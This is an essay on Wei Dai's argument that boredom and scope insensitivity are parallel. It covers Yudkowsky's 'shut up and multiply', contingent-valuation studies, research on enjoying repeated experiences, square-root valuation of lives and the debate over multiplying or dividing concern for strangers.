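# Wei Dai's "Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity" and the value of repeated experiences

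## Background: why Yudkowsky called one habit an error and the other a value

In a 2009 post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and its failures, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked readers how much they would pay to see a typical film once, and how much to see it a hundred times. Dai then asked how much they would pay to save one stranger's life, and how much to save a hundred.

Hardly anyone would pay a hundred times as much to watch a movie a hundred times instead of once, or to save a hundred strangers instead of one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose essays gave LessWrong its start, had already written about both habits and judged them in opposite ways. He ranked boredom, which makes the hundredth viewing nearly worthless, among the most important human qualities. But he thought people pay about as much to save one stranger as to save a hundred because the brain handles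 numbers badly. Dai wanted to know what justifies the difference.

Both judgements are about how value adds up. Linear valuation means treating n equal goods as worth n times as much as one. If one viewing is worth $10, a hundred are worth $1,000. Diminishing value means treating each further good of the same kind as worth less than the one before. If the first viewing is worth $10 and each later one is worth half the previous one, two are worth $15, three are worth $17.50, and the total never reaches $20. Scope insensitivity means valuing a good outcome at nearly the same amount however many people or animals it affects. It looks like an extreme case of diminishing value, though whether it expresses a value at all is part of the dispute.

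### The birds in the oil ponds

The best-known evidence for scope insensitivity comes from research that Exxon funded after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage by contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that no market sells. It hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to find out how accurate such answers are. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked three separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read about 2,000 birds, another about 20,000 and the last about 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The result surprised Desvousges, who had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

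Yudkowsky retold the study in his essay *Scope Insensitivity* and described others like it. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water six hundredfold, willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23. A plan to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees won much more support when their camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In the starkest case, which he took from the psychologist Paul Slovic, people gave far more towards treating one sick child in Israel than towards treating a group of eight that included that child, although the sum needed was the same.

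The bird study is weaker than its fame suggests. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, noted that shoppers in Atlanta malls, many of them young, had filled in the forms by themselves. The forms also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who went by the percentages saw three small losses. A few very large answers distorted the averages. The median was $25 in all three groups, but with the extreme answers trimmed, Carson found that payments rose by about $8.50 for each additional per cent of the population saved. He still counted the study as evidence of insensitivity, provided one is willing to trust a quick mall survey.

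David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people, who thought aloud as they answered. The median offers were $25, $30 and $50. Schkade and Payne found no significant effect of the number of birds, but Carson found one when he reanalysed their data. On his fitted curve, a hundred times as many birds roughly doubles the payment. He also checked a claim that Yudkowsky repeats, that people in Toronto would pay little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than those in one small region. The original graph showed a difference of about 50%, which nobody had tested statistically.

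Carson knew of more than thirty further tests with separate groups. Since everyone agreed that a survey could produce scope insensitivity, he thought the question was whether good survey design generally avoids it. That question is still open. Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, said in a foreword to its 2010 reprint that sensitivity to scope remains hard to establish. He thought this was partly because each respondent sees a single quantity with nothing to compare it to, whereas a shopper sees the alternatives side by side. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic and got an ambiguous result in their baseline analysis. The economist Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with Desvousges over how to run and interpret a related test. A complete lack of response to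 scope therefore seems to depend on the survey. The finding that values rise much less than the numbers do is more robust, and appears even in Carson's more generous readings of the bird data.

One explanation for why payments rise so little is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. They picture the same thing for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. Psychologists call this valuation by prototype. Another explanation is that people are buying moral satisfaction, the warm glow of having done their share, which depends little on the number of birds. Carson suspected a problem with the surveys, since respondents may misunderstand what is on offer or doubt that a large programme will deliver. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that someone who gives $100 for ten swans cannot give $1,000,000 for a hundred thousand, whatever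 the swans are worth. Tight budgets do explain why payments flatten at high sums, but they hardly explain why an average should stay near $80.

Whether scope insensitivity is a mistake may depend on which account is right. If people decide what to pay by picturing one bird, their answers involve no judgement about 200,000 birds, and it makes sense to call this a mistake. But if they are paying for the good feeling of giving, they may be getting exactly what they want.

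### "Shut up and multiply"

Yudkowsky treated scope insensitivity as a mistake. In *Feeling Moral* he imagines a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. Most people take the certain 400, but the gamble saves 450 on average, so Yudkowsky thinks they choose badly. He adds that most people switch to the gamble when the same options are presented as 100 certain deaths against a 10% chance of 500 deaths, which suggests that they are responding to the wording rather than the outcomes. His advice for such cases is to "shut up and multiply," which means deciding by the numbers at stake instead of by how strongly one feels about them. He states openly that this calculation assumes lives saved do not lose value as their number grows.

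LessWrong's wiki entry *Shut Up and Multiply* later qualified the advice, presenting it as a skill for cases where intuition is probably wrong and the arithmetic right. When in doubt, the entry recommends doing the calculation and then following one's gut. It also notes that readers never agreed on Yudkowsky's most notorious application, the claim that enough people getting a speck of dust in the eye is worse than one person being tortured.

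Yudkowsky defends the premise in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, starting from the eight sick children. He explains the donors' behaviour by saying that attention spread over eight faces arouses less feeling than attention fixed on one. He thinks this is a better explanation than that the donors have made a moral discovery, that one child's good fortune is worth less when other children share it. There are more than a billion other children in the world, and nobody thinks their welfare makes it pointless to help any particular child.

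The next argument concerns repeated choices. Suppose a donor will pay as much to save 5,000 people as to save 50,000. With $100 to spend, that donor will put $20 into each of five projects that save 5,000 people apiece and pass over a single $100 project that saves 50,000. The donor then saves 25,000 people instead of 50,000, but if asked directly, would prefer to save 50,000.

This is a strong case against flat valuation. It does not establish linear valuation, because a donor who values each extra life slightly less than the last would also choose the 50,000. For that, Yudkowsky relies on independence, the premise that the value of saving one person does not depend on how many others are alive or safe elsewhere. Write V(n) for the value of saving n people. If each additional person adds the same amount, V(1), then V(n) = n × V(1). Yudkowsky puts it as "3 = 1 + 1 + 1", but that equation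 only counts people, and a believer in diminishing value can accept it, so the argument depends on the premise of independence. Yudkowsky limits this premise to harms that befall different people and do not interact, which excludes a hundred viewings by one film-goer. At the end of the essay, he draws a similar line between music, where he cares about "the journey", including the composer's joy, and lives, where he multiplies.

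### Boredom as something worth keeping

Yudkowsky makes his case for boredom in Fun Theory, a series of essays from December 2008 and January 2009 about what would make a very long and comfortable future worth living in. One of the essays, *Complex Novelty*, opens with Peer, a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer is a mind running on a computer, with software that gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written comic operas and proved theorems. Now he carves table legs, has finished 162,329, and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

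Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying even though Peer is having a wonderful time. Peer has no felt boredom, the unpleasant feeling or loss of pleasure that comes with repetition, so that cannot be the complaint. He lacks a preference for novelty, which means wanting experiences to differ from one another whether or not repetition would feel boring. Yudkowsky uses "novelty" to mean learning. Peer learns nothing new from the latest table leg, and Yudkowsky says that a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time".

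A Rubik's Cube illustrates how novelty diminishes. The first cube can teach a newcomer some deep ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube is still difficult but teaches less, and a larger cube with four squares to a side adds only a little more. Learning these ideas is fun, but it leaves fewer new ones to enjoy. Yudkowsky argues that a cleverer mind need not run out of fun sooner, because it can also take on problems that a simpler mind cannot even grasp. People can solve the cube, for example, and he is willing to bet that chimpanzees cannot. He expects that as a mind's capacity grows, the supply of worthwhile problems grows by far more than that mind could use up, though he does not call his arguments for this conclusive.

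A strict rule that everything must teach something would rule out even breathing, and a month later Yudkowsky refined it by sorting activities into levels. The lowest level includes breathing, cell division and obeying the laws of physics. Everything else depends on these, and they offer so few alternatives that nobody could avoid repeating them. The highest level includes thinking and changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. These stay constant too, but they allow an immense range of particular thoughts and are closely tied to who a person is. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game as new until it can see its own code and finds the same routine running at every move. He thinks it would be a pity if the program then got bored with chess. Novelty matters at the level in between, which includes games, projects and stories. Small differences are not enough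 there, so playing one level of a video game for ever with slightly different colours each time still counts as repetition. Yudkowsky is describing how boredom ought to work in the long run, and he grants that human boredom probably does not work this way.

Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation for the preference for novelty. Any creature has to divide its time between using the best option it knows and looking for better ones. Boredom pushed human ancestors to look, and natural selection kept it for that reason. People now want novelty even when it doesn't help them find better options, much as they want sex while using birth control. Novelty has become a terminal value, something wanted for its own sake.

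In *Value is Fragile*, from late January 2009, Yudkowsky imagines a powerful mind that lacks that one value. It has nearly everything else that people care about, but no objection to repetition. It finds a single experience, optimises it, and replays it until the end of time across all the space it can reach. Yudkowsky claims that a future made of nothing else would be almost worthless, even if the experience were splendid. He then describes another mind, which always feels that it is making discoveries and finding love while doing neither. He considers its future dull as well, because the novelty is only a feeling. Both examples rely on the reader agreeing that something is missing from a life that feels excellent from the inside, and someone who thinks that only feelings matter will not agree.

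### Two objections

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky, doubted that this was the human notion of boredom. Hanson said that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, as long as they keep gaining money and status. When they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of rank and don't expect to learn from it. Yudkowsky asked whether these people eat the same food every day or see the same film every time they go to the cinema. He said their lives look repetitive because Hanson is describing them from a distance.

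The reply shows that people want variety, but it doesn't answer Hanson's sharper point, since people learn about as little from a different dinner as from a new car. If most people want variety of that sort, the preference for novelty is widespread, but Yudkowsky's account of it as a wish to learn fits some people much better than others.

Other critics thought that the bleak future could not happen. They said any agent that pursues difficult goals has to explore, because an agent stuck in one routine misses better ones. Something like boredom would therefore appear in every capable mind without anyone building it in. Yudkowsky answered with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would explore at first, looking for better ways to gather material and bend wire. As it found fewer improvements, it would search less and eventually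 just repeat the best method it had found. A person who values novelty for its own sake, by contrast, would still want it after exploration had stopped being useful.

One critic replied that the example assumes a nearly finished search. An efficient agent keeps exploring while most possibilities remain untried, and there may be a great many of them. This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's forecast, because he does not estimate how long a useful search would last. But his claim about value does not depend on the forecast. An agent that explored for a billion years for the sake of paperclips would still stop once exploring no longer yielded more of them.

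## A hundred viewings of a film and a hundred strangers saved

Dai's post starts from a similarity between boredom and scope insensitivity. In both, value fails to add up in people's feelings and in their choices. A second viewing of a film does not double the pleasure of the first, and saving two lives does not feel twice as good as saving one. The prices people would pay don't add up either. Dai points out that either failure, in feeling or in choice, can occur without the other.

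"Shut up and multiply" relies on this. A donor who follows the advice may feel no more about 200,000 birds than about 2,000, but gives as if every bird counted in full. Conversely, someone whose sympathy did grow with the numbers might still send $50 to every appeal out of habit.

Nobody gives the same advice about films. Dai says it would be absurd to watch a film a hundred times as if we weren't bored when we are. He explains that we value watching a film only for the good feelings it produces, so further viewings add no value once the pleasure is gone.

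Dai says the analogy begins to break down here, because some people claim to value saving lives apart from how it makes them feel. Others make no such claim, and those who make it disagree about whether the value of saving lives grows linearly with the number saved. Commenters on the post also had different motives. One gave to charity mainly to avoid guilt, and disliked imagining being the man who lets a swimmer drown to keep his suit dry. Another wanted to save people because those people don't want to die, and took little pleasure in the thought of having rescued them.

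A third commenter described a donor called Sally, who gives $100 a month to help stray dogs and feels good about it. Someone then points out that she thinks human lives matter more. If she keeps giving to the dogs, she will feel worse, because she will know she is paying for a pleasant feeling. So she switches to a charity that helps people, and feels good again. The commenter concluded that people value believing that they are good. Sally's feelings also seem to depend on what she thinks her money achieves, whereas a film-goer can enjoy a film without believing that watching it achieves anything.

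### Dai's test

Dai ends the post by saying that anyone who thinks lives have value apart from our feelings, and that this value is linear, needs an argument that doesn't apply equally well to boredom. He argues that the good feeling we get from thinking of saving a stranger doesn't show that strangers' lives have such value, because watching a well-made film feels good too, and nobody concludes that watching it is valuable apart from the feeling. If the feeling were enough evidence in the case of lives, we would also have a reason to watch the film a hundredth time, even if doing so made us miserable.

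One commenter asked how anyone can go from "I feel bad about this" to valuing something independently of feelings without also being able to take the same step from boredom. The reply was that the step is justified when the feeling persists after clearer thinking. But the pleasure of a good film also persists after clearer thinking, so this answer fails as well.

Years later, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai listed the post among early ones that pointed out where Yudkowsky "wasn't careful enough". That fairly describes a modest result. The test rules out arguments from good feelings, but not Yudkowsky's premise of independence, because he limited it to harms that happen to different people.

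Passing the test is not enough to make an argument convincing, though. *On Expected Utility, Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends preferring a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one person for certain. Suppose you are always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and a coin flip that saves either twice as many or nobody. Applying this seven times makes you indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 offers more lives at better odds, so you should prefer it to saving one person for certain.

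This argument doesn't apply to films, because few people would swap one viewing for a coin flip between two viewings and none. But it leaves films out only because it starts by assuming that lives add up. The essay allows for people who want somewhat more than double the lives at each flip. Someone who valued lives by the square root of their number would want four times as many, and seven flips would give a 0.8% chance of saving 16,384. That person has no reason to accept a 1% chance of saving 1,000.

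### Is a film worth only the pleasure it gives?

Dai's claim about films conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that novelty is a terminal value. Suppose a drug made every viewing as enjoyable as the first. A hundred viewings would then be worth a hundred times as much as one if only pleasure mattered, but less if novelty mattered for its own sake, because the viewer would see nothing new. In ordinary life the two views lead to much the same choices, since repetition usually reduces both the pleasure and the novelty.

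Dai's claim is plausible for a single film on a single evening. It is harder to accept for a whole life, and Dai seems to recognize this, worrying in the same post that people who edited away some of their boredoms might do one thing over and over. There would be little reason to worry if only the pleasure counted. If Yudkowsky is right, the hundredth viewing has lost value for a reason unrelated to how it feels, so the contrast with saving lives is less sharp than Dai suggests.

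### How well people predict their own boredom

Anyone who names a price for a hundred viewings is guessing how bored they will be. In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) tested such guesses in seven experiments with 3,356 participants. In the first three, everyone did something once. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy repeating it, while others repeated it.

The first experiment took place at a genetics exhibit in a Chicago science museum, where visitors could watch chicks in an incubator and learn how cloning works. O'Brien (2026) writes in *Bored?* that researchers stopped people as they left and randomly assigned them to either imagine going through the exhibit again immediately or actually do so. Both groups rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7. People who imagined a second visit expected it to be duller, but according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where O'Brien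 works, those who made one enjoyed it as much as the first.

The film experiment is closer to Dai's question. Students chose a film they had not seen but expected to like, and watched it at home. Everyday Psych's *Repeat*, a blog post about the research, reports that those who watched it again the next night enjoyed it less, but the drop was smaller than the other students had predicted. Over five rounds of a video game, players' enjoyment also fell each round, but by less than they had expected.

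O'Brien's explanation is that people can easily replay what they noticed the first time but cannot imagine what they missed. Two further experiments supported this. The size of the error depended on how complex the material was, and the amount of new detail people found the second time helped explain the error.

These mistakes can lead people to give up money or enjoyment. After watching a virtual walking tour of a city, 92% of participants chose a tour of a new city over a repeat, and most would give up part of their payment, 12% on average, to avoid the repeat. In another experiment, 61 of 81 people who had played a game for five minutes preferred to spend the next ten on their phones, but people who kept playing ended up happier.

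So the low price that people put on repeat viewings may partly be a mistake, much as Yudkowsky thinks the low price they put on extra lives is. We can't tell from the experiments how much of it is a mistake, because they involved only one repeat or a handful, and the students already enjoyed their film less on the second night. The experiments also don't settle the dispute between Dai and Yudkowsky, because people who enjoy a repeat for the new details they find may want novelty for its own sake or only for the pleasure it brings.

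O'Brien also describes an experiment in which participants received $5 a day for five days. Some bought themselves the same small treat each day, and others spent the money on someone else in the same way each day, for instance by putting it in a café's tip jar. The givers' happiness faded more slowly. Feelings about helping may therefore fade more slowly than feelings about treats, but Dai asked about a single payment that saves many people. A donor might feel as good on the fifth day as on the first and still feel no better about helping a hundred people than about helping one.

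### One film, many strangers

Several commenters thought that Dai's two questions were not parallel, because the film is the same every time while the strangers are different people. One said that a fair comparison would need a hundred copies of an idealised stranger, and wondered whether people would answer differently if they saw a list of names. Another suggested saving the same person a hundred times, and joked that the rescuer would run out of money first.

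The joke is about cost and poor prospects. If each rescue gave this unlucky person the same chance of a long life, the fifty-seventh would matter to them as much as the first. So sameness alone doesn't explain why the film loses value. A better explanation is that one person watches it all hundred times. If a hundred people each saw the film once, nobody would get bored of it. That case is closer to saving a hundred strangers, and the film's benefits add up there too.

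This leads to a stronger argument for linear valuation than any appeal to the rescuer's feelings. *Separateness of Persons*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, notes that every person in need is living the only life they have. Saving ninety-nine strangers does not reduce what the hundredth would lose by dying. But the hundredth viewing of a film does give the viewer less, so the argument passes Dai's test.

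It still leaves a gap, because the fact that each stranger has as much to lose as the next doesn't prove that we should add their losses together. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the separateness of persons to argue against that kind of adding, since someone who suffers for the benefit of others gets nothing in return. A weaker idea is that we should save the larger group. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, calls this common sense when the rescue requires no sacrifice from us, but says that finding a sound theoretical basis even for this has been surprisingly difficult. Zhang's solution starts from individuals and supports only partial aggregation, which is less than linear valuation requires.

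An appendix to Dai's post suggests a way round this problem. Dai distinguishes altruism, which treats other people's welfare as a terminal value, from cooperation, in which people with different aims take account of each other's welfare if the others do the same. A commenter replied that good cooperation should be roughly linear in lives saved. For example, if a thousand people are in danger and you are equally likely to be any of them, a plan that saves one gives you a 0.1% chance of survival and a plan that saves a hundred gives you 10%. This argument also passes Dai's test, but it covers only people who can reciprocate, and many of the strangers whom charities save cannot.

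### An adaptation or a slip in arithmetic?

Dai thought scope insensitivity was more likely to be an adaptation, as boredom is, than a failure of arithmetic. Yudkowsky sometimes writes as if it were a failure of arithmetic, and says that the brain can't multiply by eight. But the brain has little trouble multiplying by eight in other settings, and people already undervalue the second life saved, where there is hardly any arithmetic to get wrong.

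A commenter objected that exact arithmetic is a late invention that people have to learn, while the brain's native system represents numbers as rough magnitudes. There is some evidence that this system can multiply, but the commenter warned against assuming that the brain's other systems can too. For example, we may intuitively solve equations to predict the flight of a baseball without being able to solve them on paper. Another reader replied that fielders don't solve equations even unconsciously. They get to the right place by moving so that certain angles to the ball stay constant.

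Dai answered that the claim was about the relevant system's purpose, not its ability to multiply. The system isn't meant to multiply, so a brain with better arithmetic would still be insensitive to scope. This fits the example of the fielder, who only has to keep an angle constant to catch a ball. A burst of sympathy may likewise be enough for whatever purpose sympathy evolved to serve. One LessWrong commenter suggested that this purpose might be to display compassion. A student who puts on a "save Darfur" T-shirt wins the same approval if there are ten times as many victims.

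This is a reasonable guess, but Dai gives no direct evidence that natural selection favoured scope insensitivity, which could instead be a side effect of how attention works. Even if Dai is right, an evolved habit can be a bad guide. People evolved to crave sugar, and many would rather crave it less. Dai's argument stops Yudkowsky from dismissing scope insensitivity as a mere malfunction, but it doesn't settle whether people should endorse it.

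### The square-root argument

Vladimir Nesov commented that "shut up and multiply" doesn't require linear valuation. Someone can value each further life less than the one before and still decide by calculation. Yudkowsky's example compares saving 400 people for certain with a 90% chance of saving 500. If saving n people is worth √n, the first option is worth 20 and the second is worth 0.9 × √500, or about 20.1, so the gamble is still slightly better. Dai replied that the word "multiply" suggests that lives add up linearly.

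Another commenter argued that films and lives could follow exactly the same curve. Suppose that value is the square root of the number in both cases. One viewing is then worth 1 and a hundred are worth 10. But a rescuer doesn't start from zero, because billions of other people are already alive. If N people are alive without the rescue, saving n more is worth √(N + n) − √N. The larger N is, the closer the value of saving a hundred comes to a hundred times the value of saving one:

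| People already alive | Value of saving 1 | Value of saving 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.0499 | 4.14 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.499 | 99.75 |
| 8 billion | 0.00000559 | 0.000559 | 99.9999997 |

The square root of a few billion plus n hardly changes as n grows, but the hundredth life saved adds almost exactly as much to it as the first. That matters because Dai asked how saving a hundred compares with saving one. One reader confused the total with the increment, and objected that such slow growth seemed to make lives even less linear than films. Someone else explained the near-equal increments with smaller numbers. The square root of 1,000,000 is 1,000, and each further thousand adds about 0.5, giving 1,000.5, then 1,001, then 1,001.5.

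The objection does touch on a real oddity. If one life is worth 0.00000559 and a first viewing is worth 1, then seeing a film once is worth more than saving 178,000 people. Multiplying the curve for lives by a very large constant fixes this, because it makes every life worth more without changing the ratio.

The commenter who proposed the argument saw that it doesn't make value linear at every scale. On the same curve, a second 8 billion people would add only about 41% as much value as the first 8 billion. Another LessWrong user reached a similar view by imagining humanity nearly extinct. One surviving human could carry on human culture, a second would add less and a third less still. The same user thought that in today's world an extra person might even add slightly more than the last, because people benefit from having more potential friends and colleagues. Linear valuation would then be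 a good approximation only for ordinary choices.

However, the commenter was wrong to say that any curve with diminishing returns would give this result. Square roots and logarithms do, since they flatten more and more gradually, but a curve on which each life is worth half as much as the one before does not, because the value of each additional life keeps halving however many people are already alive. On that curve, saving a hundred people is always worth less than twice as much as saving one.

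The argument also depends on counting only the film-goer's own viewings, which start from zero, but counting everyone alive, whoever saved them. Someone who cared only about the lives they had saved themselves would start from zero in both cases, and would value a hundred rescues ten times as much as one. The commenter thought this attitude was not quite coherent.

quila, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out an example of the trouble it can cause. An agent values each of its actions by the square root of the lives that the action saves. It prefers a 90% chance of saving one person, worth 0.9, to a 50% chance of saving three, worth about 0.87. If it faces this choice ten times, it will save nine people on average when it could have saved fifteen. Yet if it applied the same square root to the results of all ten choices together, it would prefer the riskier series, by about 3.8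 to 3.0.

The inconsistency arises because the agent restarts its count with every choice. An agent that kept one running count of everyone it had saved would avoid it, so caring only about one's own rescues need not be incoherent. It would still be an odd kind of concern for others, because a surgeon who thought this way would have less and less reason to save each new patient.

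## Caring more about many or less about one

People don't always like it when their feelings fade. In his 2009 post, Dai mentions a music lover who regrets that a favourite piece no longer moves him as much, and a wife who wishes she were still as deeply in love with her husband. We feel similarly bad about having too little empathy. Dai thinks that people who could edit their own minds might well choose to remove such boredom.

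Dai considers this dangerous. People who removed only some of their boredoms might repeat one activity forever. Someone who removed their scope insensitivity completely might sacrifice everything else they value to help strangers, who care little about them or their values in return. If you care about each stranger a millionth as much as you care about yourself, and your concern grows in proportion to their number, eight billion strangers together matter 8,000 times as much to you as you do.

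Dai also doubts that we can safely rely on feeling bad about a feeling when deciding how to rewire the brain behind it. In the comments, someone asked why people have feelings about their feelings, since emotions seem largely hardwired. One answer was that such regrets mostly arise when a feeling breaks the norms of one's group, and that they lead people to conform or at least keep quiet. If so, guilt about a lack of empathy may partly reflect what other people want from us. The music lover's regret is harder to explain this way, because nobody else minds whether the piece still moves him.

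Dai bets that in reflective equilibrium we would reduce some of our boredoms without eliminating them, and become more empathetic without going as far as linear valuation. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements agree after careful revision of both. The two dangers are reasons to stop short of both extremes, but they don't settle how far to go. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's premise of independence will also wonder why reflection should stop partway.

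### Multiplying and dividing

Dai's February 2010 post "Shut Up and Divide?" makes the problem harder. LessWrong readers had been discussing Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murder two months earlier. (Italy's highest court finally cleared her in 2015.) Dai had been asking a user called komponisto why the others were so interested in the case, then decided it was better to ask why Dai had so little interest in it.

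Dai had been doing the reverse of "shut up and multiply". He and Yudkowsky had both noticed that scope insensitivity was crazy and had tried to make their emotions more rational. Yudkowsky multiplied his concern for one person by the number of people, which gave him an enormous concern for humanity. Dai started from his limited concern for humanity and concluded that it was crazy to care much about any random individual.

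Suppose that someone would pay $100 to save one stranger and $200 to save a million. There are then three ways to respond:

| Response | Value of saving one | Value of saving a million |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | $100 | $100,000,000 |
| Divide | $0.0002 | $200 |
| Change nothing | $100 | $200 |

Dai raises the last possibility by asking whether we should just keep our scope insensitivity, "like our boredom". Yudkowsky's complaint about repeated choices applies to it. This person would value each of a million separate appeals at $100, but a single appeal for the same million people at only $200.

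Multiplying and dividing both avoid this problem, because both value lives linearly. A multiplier and a divider who had to choose between two groups of strangers would always choose the same group, but they disagree about how much a stranger matters compared with a new coat or a holiday. Yudkowsky's argument from independence can't settle that disagreement, because it shows at most that the values of lives should add up, which they also do if each life is valued at a fiftieth of a cent.

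A commenter noted that the two approaches agree about Knox, since one person hardly matters next to billions. The commenter gave a clearer example of where they differ: you would cry more over losing a fingernail than over hearing that a thousand people had died on the far side of the planet. A divider can take this as a sign that the fingernail matters more to them, while a multiplier would give up the fingernail to save the thousand people.

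Dai asks why we should derive our values from our strong reaction to one person's suffering, when our weak reaction to the suffering of millions is just as human. We could change our emotions to care more about the many or less about the one, and both approaches seemed to have worked. Yudkowsky had devoted his life to improving humanity's prospects, and Dai had passed over the news about Knox without a second thought. Dai thought they couldn't both be right, but found it hard to say who was wrong.

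Some readers thought Dai was asking too much of emotions. One pointed out that no one could feel a quadrillion times more concern for the future of humanity than for a sick child on a train, and took the slogan to be about thinking, not feeling. Another saw no general reason to want consistent emotions, and suspected that Dai and Yudkowsky were unusually bothered by inconsistency. If people separate their decisions from their feelings, they don't need to change how they feel. But a person who decides by calculation still has to put some value on a stranger's life, and Dai asks where that value should come from.

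Multiplying also has a drawback, which one commenter illustrated with a religious tract about a Christian called Zachary Baumkletterer. With so many people starving, Zachary can't justify spending even the bare minimum on his own food. The story had troubled the commenter for years, and every haircut or trip to the cinema felt like killing someone. Another reader, who ran the site Giving What We Can, suggested making such decisions very rarely, perhaps once a year. Donors would commit to giving away a large part of their income, then live within what remains without agonising over each purchase. This is a practical version of the compromise that Dai had predicted, though someone who multiplied strictly would ask why the donors keep so much.

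### Attempts to break the symmetry

Dai brought the argument to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, in a post called *Questioning the Foundations of EA*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donated money and time. Many of its members trace their views to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that if we ought to save a child drowning in front of us, we ought to help distant children too. Dai thought dividing also worked against this argument. Singer starts from our strong concern for the nearby child and extends it to distant ones, but someone could instead start from our weak concern for distant children and conclude that the nearby child matters less than we thought.

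Few people would accept that conclusion, and one commenter explained why caring more and caring less might not be equal options. The commenter often didn't want to help strangers but did "want to want to" help them, and had no matching desire to care less. They also admitted to arguing unfairly for effective altruism by asking people to generalise their occasional wish to help strangers but not their more common lack of interest.

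This asymmetry is real for anyone who has such desires, and reflective equilibrium should take account of what people want to want. But Dai's earlier warning applies here too. If other people praise us for caring and never for indifference, we may come to wish we cared more, whether or not strangers matter. A reader of the 2010 post had similarly said that other people would much rather we changed our actions to fit our values than our values to fit our actions, because they can use our values to influence us.

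Another commenter thought that our intuitions stop scaling at a few hundred people, because human concern evolved in tribes no larger than that. So when our reactions to small and large numbers conflict, the commenter argued, we should trust the small-scale reaction and extend it. Daniel Kirmani replied that this proves too much. The sex drive evolved before condoms and the love of sweet food before industrial farming, but that doesn't mean we should now have as many children or drink as much corn syrup as possible.

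The commenter answered that these cases involve new circumstances and no conflict between small and large numbers. That is fair, but a third example from Kirmani, hostility to people who look different, is harder to dismiss. Dai pointed out that early humans also dealt with neighbouring tribes, whom they cared about much less and sometimes raided. If we should extend the compassion people felt inside the tribe, we need a reason not to extend the contempt they felt for outsiders.

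The evolutionary argument also gets the numbers wrong, since scope insensitivity begins with the second person saved, not the three-hundredth. A reader of the 2010 post had drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. Because empathy evolved for small groups, this reader thought large societies should rely on money and formal institutions and expect little from empathy.

### Do we care about people because we know them?

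The philosopher Richard Y Chappell offers a reason to trust our concern for individuals that doesn't depend on evolution. In *leveling up impartiality*, he observes that the better we know someone, the more we tend to care about them and the more reasons we see to wish them well. Those reasons seem to lie in what the person is like, and they existed before we met them. So when we feel little for a stranger, the best explanation is that such reasons exist but we can't yet see them. Chappell concludes that impartiality should raise our concern for strangers to the level we think right for the people we know best.

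Dai thought this was false as a description of how people care. Fathers care more about their own children whom they have never seen than about other people's children. Many spouses, like the wife in the 2009 post, know their partners better every year but love them less. Dai thought most differences in how much we care come from relationships, such as being related to someone or having been helped by them. Evolution explains these easily, because helping relatives spreads shared genes and helping friends wins allies.

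Chappell replied that he was starting from the general rule that we care more about people we know and reasoning from what we appreciate in them, rather than giving a full account of emotions. He compared this to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that when we recognise a reason to relieve our own pain, we recognise a reason that ought to count for anyone. We can then infer that other people's pains, and the people they love, give us similar reasons.

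To show how weak the general rule was, Dai imagined someone you know drowning in one pond and a stranger drowning in another, slightly closer one. You will never see either of them again. Dai asked what fraction of the people you know, including colleagues, you would instinctively run past the stranger to save. Chappell said perhaps 90 to 99%, and was baffled that Dai expected a low figure. They agreed that they might differ psychologically.

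The ponds could not have settled the matter anyway, since someone who runs to a colleague might do so because they appreciate what the colleague is like or because the colleague is an ally. A better defence of Chappell's argument is that explaining why a father loves his child doesn't show that other children are less worth loving. We learn about people by knowing them, and a divider gives priority to the reaction we have when we know least. That seems a good reason to prefer caring more to caring less, though it is weaker for someone who, like Dai, examines their own affections and finds that they rest mostly on relationships.

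In *Marginal Persuasion*, Chappell (2025) asks a more modest question, whether people should be slightly more or slightly less impartial and attentive to scale than they are now. He thinks they should obviously be more so, though he understands why some people reject the most extreme forms of impartial concern. His answer is close to Dai's 2009 bet.

### A machine that changes how much you care

The longest argument in the 2022 thread began with a commenter who said that caring is a higher virtue than consistency. In the commenter's view, people can become consistent by dividing (caring less about one) or multiplying (caring more about many), but only multiplying also makes them caring. The commenter added that hardly anyone's idea of utopia is full of people who are indifferent to strangers.

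Dai responded by imagining a machine that modifies brains and asking what a hundred random people would choose to do with it. They could multiply, which would make them care much more about humanity in aggregate than about their friends, their family and themselves; divide, which would make them care much less than they do now about strangers they happen to meet; or change nothing. Dai doubted that most of them would multiply.

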